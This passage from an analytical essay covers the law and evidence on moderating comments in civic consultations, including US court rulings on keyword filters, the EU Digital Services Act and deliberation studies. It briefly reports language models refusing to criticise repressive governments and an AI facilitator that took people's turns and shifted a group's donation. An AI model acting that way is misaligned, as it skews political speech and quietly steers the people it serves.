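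The Covenant binds states, but companies make much of the software. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of this gap, although they are not law. Under them, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm, look for such harm in advance and help to remedy any that it causes.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has applied the Principles to makers of language models. Concern about government pressure prompted the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which found that the models it tested refused to criticise repressive governments more often than other governments. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harm it is linked to only through a business relationship. The Board concludes that a model maker should address harm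 in its customers' products and help those customers understand when government pressure has influenced a response. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting demands should look for ways to honour international human rights.

The vendor that sells a city its deliberation tool may use a model made by another company. In Hendrix's interview *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025), Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law says that if Meta decided pro-Palestinian content was terrorist content, another platform using Meta's model could end up removing it too, unless someone deliberately changed that. Users may not know which company to appeal to, and the companies themselves may not know how the model reached its decision.

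Under Principle 5 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states should oversee the businesses they hire for services that affect human rights. Some of this responsibility falls on the city, so it can't deal with a complaint by blaming the vendor's model. It needs a contract that requires the vendor to find out what happened.

### When American law treats the host as government

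The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains only government, so a court has to establish whether the government removed a comment. This is easy on a city's own consultation site but harder when a councillor uses a personal Facebook page to ask for views on housing.

*Lindke v. Freed* (2024) concerned James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, who posted mostly about his family but also about city business. He deleted a resident's complaints about the city's response to the pandemic and later blocked him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an official who deletes comments or blocks someone acts for the government only if he had actual authority to speak for it on the matter and claimed to be using that authority in the post. A post that invokes the official's authority to announce something not available elsewhere is official, while one that repeats available information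 is more likely to be personal. Freed had once shared a link to a city survey on housing. Under this test, he might well have been allowed to delete replies to his post, but the city couldn't have deleted survey answers just because it disliked them.

Hiring a contractor probably doesn't free a city from these limits. The Court in *Lindke* cited *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), in which a private amusement park's guard acted for the state because he used a deputy sheriff's powers to enforce the park's racial segregation. By analogy, a vendor that removes comments under a city's rules and authority uses the city's power. A nonprofit that runs its own forum is in a different position. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court held that the First Amendment did not bind the private operator of public-access television channels in New York.

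Private hosts also have free-speech rights. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) dealt with laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid, but the majority wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expression. According to Mei (2026), once moderation counts as editorial judgement, laws that compel or prohibit it are presumptively unconstitutional. Mei worries that this separates the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. These rights allow the charity in Georgia to run a debate on housing and delete every comment against the hostel.

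Justice Barrett agreed with the majority in *Moody*, but in a separate opinion she questioned whether automated moderation always involves an expressive choice by a human being. Her example was a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model determine what is hateful. The majority did not address this question, so a private host that wants the full protection of *Moody* would be safer writing its own rules.

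### Public forums and viewpoint discrimination

The limits on a government host depend on what kind of space it has opened. Officials can rarely restrict speech because of its content in a park or in a space they have deliberately opened for general discussion. A space for certain subjects or groups is a limited public forum, where the government may keep people to the subject if its rules are viewpoint neutral and reasonable in light of the forum's purpose. A city's housing consultation would very likely be a limited public forum. In *Developments in Constitutional Law*, a briefing for Wisconsin legislators, Henning (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has not yet applied this analysis to public officials' social media. The law on comment sections therefore comes from lower courts, whose rulings bind only their own regions.

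A rule that comments must concern housing is viewpoint-neutral, because people on every side can follow it. A ban on a list of swear words is probably neutral too. A ban on comments hostile to migrants discriminates by viewpoint, and so, less obviously, does a ban on offensive comments. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against registering trademarks that disparage people, and Justice Alito wrote that giving offence is a viewpoint.

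*Moms for Liberty v. Brevard Public Schools* (2024) concerned a Florida school board that barred "abusive" and "personally directed" remarks by members of the public at its meetings. The chair first said "abusive" meant yelling, screaming and profanity, but enforced the rule against terms that people generally agree are unacceptable. The federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that this was viewpoint discrimination and that the ban on personally directed remarks was unreasonable. A city in those states that banned "inflammatory" language, as the Nevada Forum does, would need to define the term by more than what its moderators found unacceptable.

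Officials are often the people who take offence. Jackson, Mississippi, banned "personal, impertinent, or slanderous remarks" during public comment, and a council member objected when a resident criticised the municipal clerk's performance. *Mississippi's capital settles free speech lawsuit* (FIRE, 2026) reports that the city has since settled a resident's lawsuit and agreed to reform its rules. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, is a campaign group that had warned the city about the rules. *Court upholds veteran's First Amendment rights* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against a naval base in Georgia that had banned an army veteran from its Facebook page after he questioned its response to a power outage. A rule that removed the shopkeeper's complaint about the council because it was disrespectful to councillors would face similar legal problems.

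### Two rulings on keyword filters

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds biomedical research, banned "off-topic" comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. It said it lacked the staff to read every comment, so it enforced the ban only with filters that hid any comment containing a listed word. The list included "animal", "monkey", "testing", "cruel" and "torture". It also included "PETA", an animal-rights group, until a few months after the group sued.

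In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), Judge Garcia, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that NIH's off-topic rule was unreasonable as the filters applied it. NIH often posted about research on animals, so animal testing could hardly be off-topic in general. The filters would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel" on a photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish, where the government admitted that comments about animal testing were on topic. NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its own moderators.

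Garcia also objected that the filters ignored the subject of the post, that nobody checked what they had hidden, and that commenters typically received no notice and had little chance of getting a comment restored. By contrast, the Supreme Court had upheld pornography filters in public libraries partly because a librarian could easily unblock a site on request. The listed words also skewed sharply against critics of animal testing. But Garcia's court had already found the rule unreasonable, so it did not decide whether the choice of words was itself viewpoint discrimination.

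Madeline Krasno, who had joined PETA in that case, also sued the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where she had cared for laboratory primates as a student. The university hid her comments both manually and with keyword filters. It also restricted her Instagram account for four months, and it had restricted no one else's by the time she sued. Under a post about dairy cows, it hid her comment calling for people to stop exploiting animals but left up a comment from another user who hoped to be admitted the next year. Krasno later got past the filters by changing the spelling of words and putting spaces between their letters.

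The appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana went further than the court in Washington. In *Madeline Krasno v. Jennifer Mnookin* (2025), Judge Pryor held that the off-topic rule, as the university applied it to Krasno, was unreasonable and biased against her viewpoint. Opponents of animal testing were the most likely to use many of the filtered words. The university had also admitted hiding an on-topic comment in which Krasno contrasted its treatment of laboratory animals with its care for a dog with cancer. The case then returned to the lower court, which in December 2025 declared her rights but refused an injunction as unnecessary.

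Both courts accepted that a government host may keep a discussion on topic. In *University of Wisconsin-Madison Censored Animal-Rights Activist on Instagram and Facebook*, Goldman (2025) reads *Krasno* as allowing only a narrow kind of rule, one that is neutral, reasonable and detailed, and is not a list of banned words.

Judge Easterbrook, dissenting in *Krasno*, compared the comments to letters in the university's alumni magazine, which its editor is free to reject. He relied on *Moody* to argue that a selection of other people's speech is the university's own speech. He thought it made no difference that software did the selecting, since people had written the rules. The majority replied that any government body could then escape review simply by adopting a policy. That reply is strong, particularly for a consultation, because its purpose is to hear from residents rather than from the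 city.

A more practical objection is that strict rules may lead agencies to close their comment sections. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* agrees with the outcome but argues that the volume of online comments makes some vagueness and overbreadth unavoidable and manual correction infeasible. It says courts should weigh that volume when they judge a filter. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an agency with popular social media pages, but much less so for a consultation the size of the one with California's state employees, where a few people could read everything the filter held back.

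### An AI filter on a city's consultation site

Neither ruling concerned a deliberation tool or a filter that interprets meaning, so applying them to a language model on a city's site requires inference. In a court brief, FIRE (2023) argued that a keyword filter's automated decision-making is an unreasonable way to enforce an off-topic rule online. But the appeals courts objected to particular defects, not to automation itself, and a language model would fix some of them.

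A model that reads the consultation question along with each comment could correctly classify a comment about cruelty to zebrafish as on topic under a picture of a zebrafish. But a city that only instructs the model to "remove off-topic or disrespectful comments" has defined the rule no better than NIH did. The model will apply some standard, but the city couldn't explain it to a judge. The city would do better to define the terms, give examples from several sides, tell commenters when their comments are removed and have staff restore comments that were removed by mistake.

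Bias would also be harder to prove with a language model because it has no keyword list. Krasno could point to a list that included "vivisection" and "torture", but a critic of a language model would have to submit matching comments from both sides and compare the results. Even a large gap in how the model treated the two sides might not count as viewpoint discrimination if the city neither intended it nor knew of it, because courts usually ask whether the speaker's opinion was the rationale for the restriction. The gap could still be evidence that the filter was unreasonable, since the court in *Tabak* gave weight to the skew of the keywords without deciding whether they were discriminatory.

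Better filters could also let cities argue in their defence that the comments they publish are their own speech, though this should usually fail. The argument would draw on Pryor, who held that comments on the university's pages remained private speech partly because the filters were passive and did not evaluate substance. A language model does evaluate substance, and under Polis's strict setting a host approves every statement in advance. But Pryor had in mind officials who publish only comments that suit the institution's image, and Goldman thinks filtering could turn comments into government speech only in extreme cases.

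The government-speech argument is much stronger for a summary than for residents' comments. A report by a city's staff or software on what residents said is presumably the city's own speech, which need not be viewpoint neutral. A resident who could sue over a deleted comment may therefore have no First Amendment claim when the summary omits the same opinion.

Goldman also warns that Facebook's own moderation may block comments that a government page has to allow. If governments can't override that moderation, he suggests, they may be unable to run Facebook accounts that accept comments. The same reasoning would apply to a model that refuses to process lawful opinions about immigration, although a city can avoid the problem by sending refused comments to staff.

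### Neutrality rules for models that federal agencies buy

The cases above concern what a government does with a filter. A separate policy, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*), directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

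The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The policy takes effect through contracts. A vendor that does not comply or correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order does not bind states, cities or charities, although many of them will use the same models. It would also miss much of the bias that concerns a host. A model that removed more comments from one side because of a quirk in its training data would comply, since its developer didn't intend the bias. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma, so vendors can tell which political leaning the administration objects to more easily than how to test for neutrality.

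### Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies much the same tests as the Covenant to public authorities in 46 countries. Since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 10 protects ideas that offend, shock or disturb. But the Court also lets states punish people for leaving hateful comments up. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), it upheld the conviction of a local politician who had failed to promptly remove other people's comments about Muslims from his public Facebook page. Unlike an American host, whose main concern is what it deletes, a European host also has to consider whether it could be punished for comments it leaves up.

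The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how online services moderate content. Article 14 requires every service that transmits or stores users' content to explain its restrictions in plain language, including any use of algorithms and human review. The service must also enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

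Services that store what users submit have further duties. If they remove or demote a comment because it is illegal or breaks the rules, Article 17 requires them to tell the author which facts and rule they relied on, whether they used automation, and how to challenge the decision. Article 18 requires them to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which would cover the call to burn the hostel.

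A service that also spreads users' content to the public is an "online platform". Its users have at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, they can also take the dispute to an independent body. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from these platform duties, but they must still give reasons for their decisions.

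Whether the Act covers a civic tool depends on definitions written with commercial services in mind. It applies to services "normally provided for remuneration". A company that hosts consultations for cities for a fee probably qualifies, since EU courts don't require the user to be the one who pays. A city that runs free software such as adhocracy+ on its own server, as part of its public duties, may well fall outside the Act, though the Convention still binds it. A comment box that is a minor feature of another service, such as a newspaper's site, doesn't make that service an online platform. That exception would hardly apply to a tool whose main purpose is public discussion.

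Even where the Act applies, the service doesn't have to give reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the author, which may be the case in an anonymous Polis conversation. It also doesn't have to give reasons when a comment ranks low because a model rated it as poorly argued, or when a summary leaves out an opinion, since the service hasn't found that the comment broke a rule in either case.

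### Different answers on the same comment

All these regimes protect the comment that only demands an end to immigration from removal by a public host, and none protects the call to burn down the hostel tonight. They disagree most about the comment that calls migrants subhuman.

The city in Georgia would probably have to leave the comment up in the housing consultation, though it could publish a reply. The comment is on topic and contains no threat or call to imminent crime, and a ban on degrading people would face the same objection as the law against disparaging trademarks. The charity in Georgia could delete the comment without giving a reason.

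In Germany, the comment may be a crime. Section 130 of the Criminal Code makes it an offense to attack the human dignity of part of the population, including by maliciously degrading that group, in a way that is liable to disturb the public peace. A commercial vendor that hosts the city's consultation can become liable if it knows that a comment is illegal and does not act quickly. Unlike the American charity, the vendor generally has to give the author an explanation if it removes the comment.

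The two cities' obligations differ less for the polite proposal about foreign-born voters. The city in Georgia would have to keep it if the topic were voting rights, but could exclude it from a discussion of housing under a clear rule that applied to everyone. A German city would probably not have to remove it, and would have to justify any removal under Article 10.

Under a neutral ban on swearing, the city in Georgia can probably remove the profane demand to stop immigration, but it has to keep the "subhuman" comment. This result conflicts with the priorities of Kümpel and Unkel's readers. If a vendor sells both cities the same filter with the same settings, the city in Georgia may break the law if the filter removes degrading comments, and the city in Germany may break it if the filter keeps them.

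## What do groups lose when dissent is removed, and when abuse is left up?

The law leaves the cities in Georgia and Germany many choices, such as how strict to make the filter and what to do with borderline comments. To choose well, a host needs to know what harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly removing a comment denies its author a say and deprives the other participants of an argument. Abuse that breaks the rules but stays up may drive people out of the discussion.

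A direct test would delete dissenting comments at random from some public deliberations and leave abuse up in others. Nobody seems to have run one, and it would be hard to get ethics approval for leaving abuse up. The evidence comes from small groups in laboratories, deliberations that differed in design, and websites where people discuss news, science or each other.

### How dissent affects the people who disagree with it

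Psychologists can test Mill's claim that people benefit from hearing their opinions challenged, even wrongly. Nemeth and Kwan (1987), in *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions*, showed people in groups of four strings of letters like "tDOGe" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Nearly everyone saw "dog". The experimenters told some participants that three of the four had first seen "god", reading backwards, and told others that only one had. Everyone then listed all the words they could find in new strings. Participants who believed the majority had read backwards copied that method and neglected the others. Those who believed only one person had done so tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

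Nemeth's explanation is that people assume a majority is right and look at the problem from its point of view. They assume a lone dissenter is wrong, but the disagreement makes them reexamine the problem for themselves.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to discuss four job candidates and choose one. They divided the information among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all started out favouring the same wrong candidate almost never chose the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. By analogy, a mistaken objection to the Harbour Street hostel could still be useful if it gets the other residents to say what they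 know.

Unlike word puzzles and hiring exercises, a question about where to house migrants may not have a right answer. Disagreement also has drawbacks. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled studies of work teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. Struggling teams may simply argue more, so this finding doesn't overturn the experimental results, but it is a reason not to expect every dispute to help.

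A host could try to replace lost dissent by commissioning the opposing case, as Manin recommends. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a person who really held the minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions, whatever the group knew about the role-player's own opinion. A case against the hostel written by city staff is therefore a useful addition, but it probably won't fully replace a real opponent's deleted comment.

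Software can also supply missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added them to online group discussions. Groups with the bot covered more arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. Participation did not become more balanced, however, and in the second of two experiments, participants with the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part. A host that used such a bot to make up for a filter that removed too much would recover some of the arguments, but the people whose comments were removed would still not be heard.

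### Like-minded groups and balanced ones

If a filter removes mostly one side's comments, the people who remain hear mostly from those who agree with them. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied discussion among like-minded people. They brought together 63 people in Colorado, in ten groups of about six, with liberal groups from Boulder and conservative groups from Colorado Springs. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Disagreement within each group shrank, while the two cities moved further apart.

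Sunstein gives two main reasons for such shifts. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people hear favor the same side, and people adjust their opinions to stay in good standing with the others. A biased filter would reproduce the first effect even in a consultation with mixed views, because participants can only weigh the arguments that get through. The second effect would probably be weaker on an anonymous site.

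The political scientist James Fishkin designed Deliberative Polling to prevent this drift. Organisers recruit a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing materials and put people with different views in the same small groups. Participants question opposing experts, and moderators are trained to stay neutral. Participants don't have to agree on anything, and they answer the same confidential survey before and afterwards. The Colorado groups had no moderators or balanced briefings. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that 523 people took part in the best-known face-to-face event, and that Republicans and Democrats were closer afterwards on many of the issues that had divided them most.

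*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a larger event in 2021, which Fishkin's team ran on the Stanford platform without human moderators. A national sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 small groups, and a separate sample of 661 answered the same questions without deliberating. The deliberators' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Republicans came to support several measures to speed up renewable energy, and Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear power plants. The discussion did not eliminate Republican dissent, since most Republicans still distrusted a fixed 2050 deadline for ending the use of oil and gas.

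The comparison sample makes it unlikely that news events caused the changes. But the researchers define depolarisation as the two parties' average positions moving closer together, which can happen even if an opinion held by 3 percent of participants vanishes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in deliberations, also concludes that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, in patterns that standard measures of polarisation may miss.

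Having a mix of views in a group may matter less than good procedure. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) sorted 207 Finns by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups, all with facilitators, briefing materials and rules of discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people opposed to immigration grew more tolerant even when they talked only with other opponents. Together with the Colorado result, this suggests that discussion among like-minded people is riskiest when nobody supplies the arguments they lack, although the two experiments differed in country, topic and many other respects.

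Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) argue in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* that people with little power should sometimes deliberate among themselves before joining a mixed group, where they may defer to more confident speakers. They studied a forum on municipal broadband in Silicon Valley that recruited mainly from disadvantaged groups. Its members learned about the subject, gained political confidence, considered a range of views and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. The case shows that people can share a social position without sharing an opinion, so a separate group of migrants in the hostel consultation would not necessarily behave like the liberals in Boulder. However, this was a single forum with no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether a mixed one would have done worse.

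### Who takes part less when a discussion is hostile

Some people speak less in a group even when nobody breaks a rule. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five discuss how a society should distribute income, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. When women were few and the group decided by majority, they spoke much less than their share of the time, and other members saw them as less influential. The gap disappeared when women were numerous under majority rule, or when they were few but the group had to be unanimous, which gave each of them a veto. In a later analysis of the same discussions, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014) found that outnumbered women under majority rule also received more negative interruptions, though a toxicity filter would have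 found almost nothing to remove. These studies are good evidence about deliberation because the researchers timed the speeches rather than asking people how included they felt.

Evidence about open abuse comes mostly from settings other than deliberation. For *Toxic Comments Are Associated with Reduced Activity of Volunteer Editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed 57 million comments left on volunteer editors' personal discussion pages, across six languages. They estimate that a toxic comment was associated with a short-term loss of between half a day and two days of activity per editor, and with a higher risk that the editor would leave for good. Some of those editors were probably already in a quarrel that would have discouraged them anyway. The study is still relevant because it records what people did after somebody attacked them, and because Wikipedia's editors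 share a task, as participants in a deliberation do.

Hostility does not reduce everyone's activity, however. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022), participants installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. That group spent less time on the sites, although their own writing became less toxic. In a further experiment, toxic posts aroused curiosity. These findings are compatible with those from Wikipedia because the participants were mostly onlookers, while the Wikipedia editors were targets. A host that judges its moderation by total activity could therefore miss the loss of people under attack, because the quarrel attracts others.

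The best experimental evidence on increasing participation comes from r/science, a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers at the time. Matias (2019), in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would show the community's rules at the top. Showing the rules increased participation by newcomers by 70 percent on average and made their comments over 8 percentage points more likely to comply. The intervention deletes nothing, which makes it attractive to a host worried about wrongful removal. But r/science also bans jokes and personal anecdotes, so better compliance there doesn't necessarily mean less harassment. We also don't know whether the newcomers who felt encouraged included people with unpopular opinions, some of whom could well be deterred by a notice against "inflammatory language".

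*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) examines what changed after *The New York Times* began using AI to help moderate comments in 2017. Until then, staff had read every comment before publication. Afterward, a model trained on their past decisions estimated how likely they were to reject each comment, and staff checked samples at different levels of risk. Rajadesingan compared the twelve months before the change with the same calendar months four years later, using 79,824 articles and 3.6 million published comments.

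The newspaper opened far more articles to comments, with the estimated share rising from 12 to 27 percent for articles on contentious social issues and from 9 to 25 percent for others. Rajadesingan stresses that the second increase is larger, which is true in odds, but the two are nearly the same in percentage points (15 and 16). The quality of the published comments hardly changed. Google's classifiers labelled 1.9 percent of sampled comments on social issues as toxic before the change and 2.9 percent after it, while the inflammatory share fell from 30.5 to 29.4 percent.

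The most prolific commenters went from commenting on about 9 articles a month to 11.5, while less active people showed no significant change. The share of commenters who rarely wrote fell from 59 to 52 percent. The newspaper was also gaining subscribers quickly and the country's politics had changed, so we can't be certain that the software caused any of this. Rajadesingan had no access to rejected comments, so the stable quality of published comments is equally consistent with accurate moderation and with a model that rejected one side's polite opinions.

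### Automated and human moderators in live deliberations

Human moderators can suppress dissent. Alice Siu, who helps lead work on the Stanford platform, said in a webinar reported by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that some moderators keep adding their own views even after much training, which can deter participants from saying what they think. Heavier moderation may also make a discussion seem less fair. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity* (2019) reports an experiment in which 510 people in Singapore discussed population policy online. Participants under heavier moderation rated the procedure as less fair and the resulting policy as less legitimate, though these ratings don't measure who spoke.

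The platform's developers view it favourably compared with human moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes participants' evaluations as equal to or higher than those from projects with human moderators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) quotes some of the survey statements behind an earlier claim of equal quality, including "opposing arguments were considered". But these comparisons are between separate events with different participants and sometimes different topics, so factors other than the moderator could also explain the scores.

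In the randomised trial in Finland, opinions shifted similarly with and without human moderators, but participants were less satisfied without them. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, report on a citizens' parliament of 671 people who discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. Of the 200 who met face to face, 95 percent were very or quite satisfied, compared with 93 percent of the 234 who met online with a human moderator and 83 percent of the 237 who used the Stanford platform. Since the two groups with human moderators were almost equally satisfied, being online can't explain most of the gap. The lack of a human moderator might, but so might the software, because the human-moderated online groups met on Zoom (Herne and Grönlund, *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*), which, unlike the Stanford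 platform, does not cut people off after 45 seconds.

Grönlund and colleagues consider automated discussion a workable way to keep costs down, but they also write that the format affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was, and that the automated groups were somewhat less satisfied than the others. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an article for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, which helped pay for the project, omits this qualification. It quotes Grönlund as saying that the format does not seem to have significantly affected participants' experience.

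The researchers also asked participants in the trial whether they felt heard. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave an average of 9.1 both to the statement that others had listened to them and their views and to feeling safe to say honestly what they thought. Pressure to agree with others averaged 2.1. The researchers did not publish these scores by format. They said they would present differences between formats where these were statistically significant, so any gap on this question may have been small, but they also said that nearly all ratings were lowest in the automated groups.

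Even a separate average for each format would not show whether dissenters felt heard. In a group of ten, if nine people answer 10 and the tenth answers 1, the average is still 9.1. To find out, a host should compare the answers of people whose views were rare in their own group with everyone else's. The Finnish organisers surveyed opinions beforehand, so they could presumably make that comparison.

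In a second trial, in Nepal, the organisers assigned 268 people to an audio-only version of the platform. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there despite more technical difficulties.

The platform lets participants help judge whether a speaker is abusive or off-topic. As Gelauff and colleagues describe it, software transcribes the conversation live, checks it against a list of words and gives it a toxicity score. Participants can also report someone as abusive or off-topic. The platform then polls everyone in the room except the accuser and the accused, and sends the result to a human supervisor, who can stop a person from speaking for a while or block them permanently. The supervisor is a sensible safeguard against an inaccurate toxicity score, but the poll protects a lone dissenter less well, because the people voting on whether the speaker is off-topic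 also disagree with what the speaker said.

A majority on the platform can also close a subject. If more than half of those who respond to a poll, and at least two people, want to move on, the group goes to the next item once everyone already waiting has spoken. This protects a dissenter who has joined the queue but not one who is still working out a reply. In early tests, the developers tried a queue that weighted speakers to make participation slightly more equal, but dropped it because participants preferred a queue whose order they could see.

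Newer facilitators based on language models may widen the gap between how included participants feel and how included they are. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which groups decided how to divide money between charities. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator and often described it as inclusive, so a host that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the other results. People's shares of the conversation became no more equal, the facilitator took some of the turns that humans would otherwise have had, and the groups did not reach significantly more agreement. One version of the facilitator also lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, which changed the actual donation.

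### When both losses fall on the same people

Removing a comment does not usually silence the commenter for good. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software deletes comments that score above a threshold, so the researchers compared people whose comments scored just above it with similar people whose comments scored just below. After a deletion, people commented less for a time, and they broke fewer rules for longer than that. In short threads, other participants also broke fewer rules.

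That is reassuring about the borderline comments that trouble hosts most. But someone who goes quiet on Facebook for a week can return later, while someone who does so in a week-long consultation would miss their only chance to speak. Because the study counts comments, it also doesn't show whether people came back with the same opinion or a safer one.

Removing a post can also affect people who only see it happen. In *People Who Share Encounters with Racism Are Silenced Online by Humans and Machines*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) studied posts on a neighbourhood social network. Moderation software and users both disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed thought less well of the community and of their own place in it. Their reaction to the moderation resembles the loss of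 assurance that Waldron attributes to hate speech.

The people silenced when a filter removes too much are often the same people whom abuse can silence when the filter removes too little. Suppose a migrant living in the hostel writes, "A man on Harbour Street told me I was subhuman," while another resident writes that migrants are subhuman. A filter that reacts to the word "subhuman" may give both comments high toxicity scores. If the city sets a strict threshold, it removes the migrant's testimony along with the insult. If it sets a lenient one, both stay up, and the migrant may not write again. The migrant may also be one of the few participants who want the hostel closed, in which case the city loses a minority opinion too. When the two comments have similar scores, no threshold avoids both losses, so the city needs a filter or a reviewer that can tell a person reporting abuse from a person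 committing it.

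## How far do people agree on what should be removed?

To test whether a filter correctly separates a migrant's report of abuse from a resident's abusive comment, a host has to compare the filter's decisions with correct ones. In practice, the "correct" decisions are the opinions of whoever labelled the test comments. Suppose two moderators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 comments from the hostel consultation and each remove ten, but only four of the comments they remove are the same. If the city tested a filter that copied Ana perfectly, it would find no errors using Ana's decisions but twelve using Ben's, with six comments wrongly removed and six missed.

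Researchers who build test sets often settle such disagreements by a vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority of the annotators, the people who label the comments. Another 27 bring in extra annotators, and eight hold meetings. Nine discard the comments that annotators disagreed about, and removing these hard cases makes any filter tested on the rest look more accurate. More than half of the datasets give no information about who the annotators were, so a host that buys a filter trained on one of them can't tell whose judgments it reflects.

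A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement about which comments are toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that scored toxicity filters by the probability that they rank a toxic comment above an acceptable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The score fell from 0.95 against majority labels to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority.

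### Agreement beyond chance

Ana and Ben agree on 88 of the 100 comments, since they both remove four and both keep 84. That sounds high, but they each keep nearly everything, so they would often agree even if they picked their ten removals at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comments on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Ana and Ben would both remove a comment by chance with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which puts them a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they had only one removal in common, they would agree on 82 comments, but kappa would be zero. A negative kappa means people agree less often than they would by chance.

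Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more people. For each comment, it measures the share of pairs of people who agree. If two of three moderators keep a comment and the third removes it, one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares over all comments replaces p_o, and p_e is calculated from the overall shares of decisions to keep and to remove.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same, as they are when moderators rarely remove anything. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people applied a checklist to medical records. On one item they agreed 97 percent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.027. Knowing the removal rate therefore helps in interpreting kappa. There is also no settled threshold for a good kappa. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, anything up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement,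 but they based the cut-offs on personal opinion.

### Moderators of civic and debate forums

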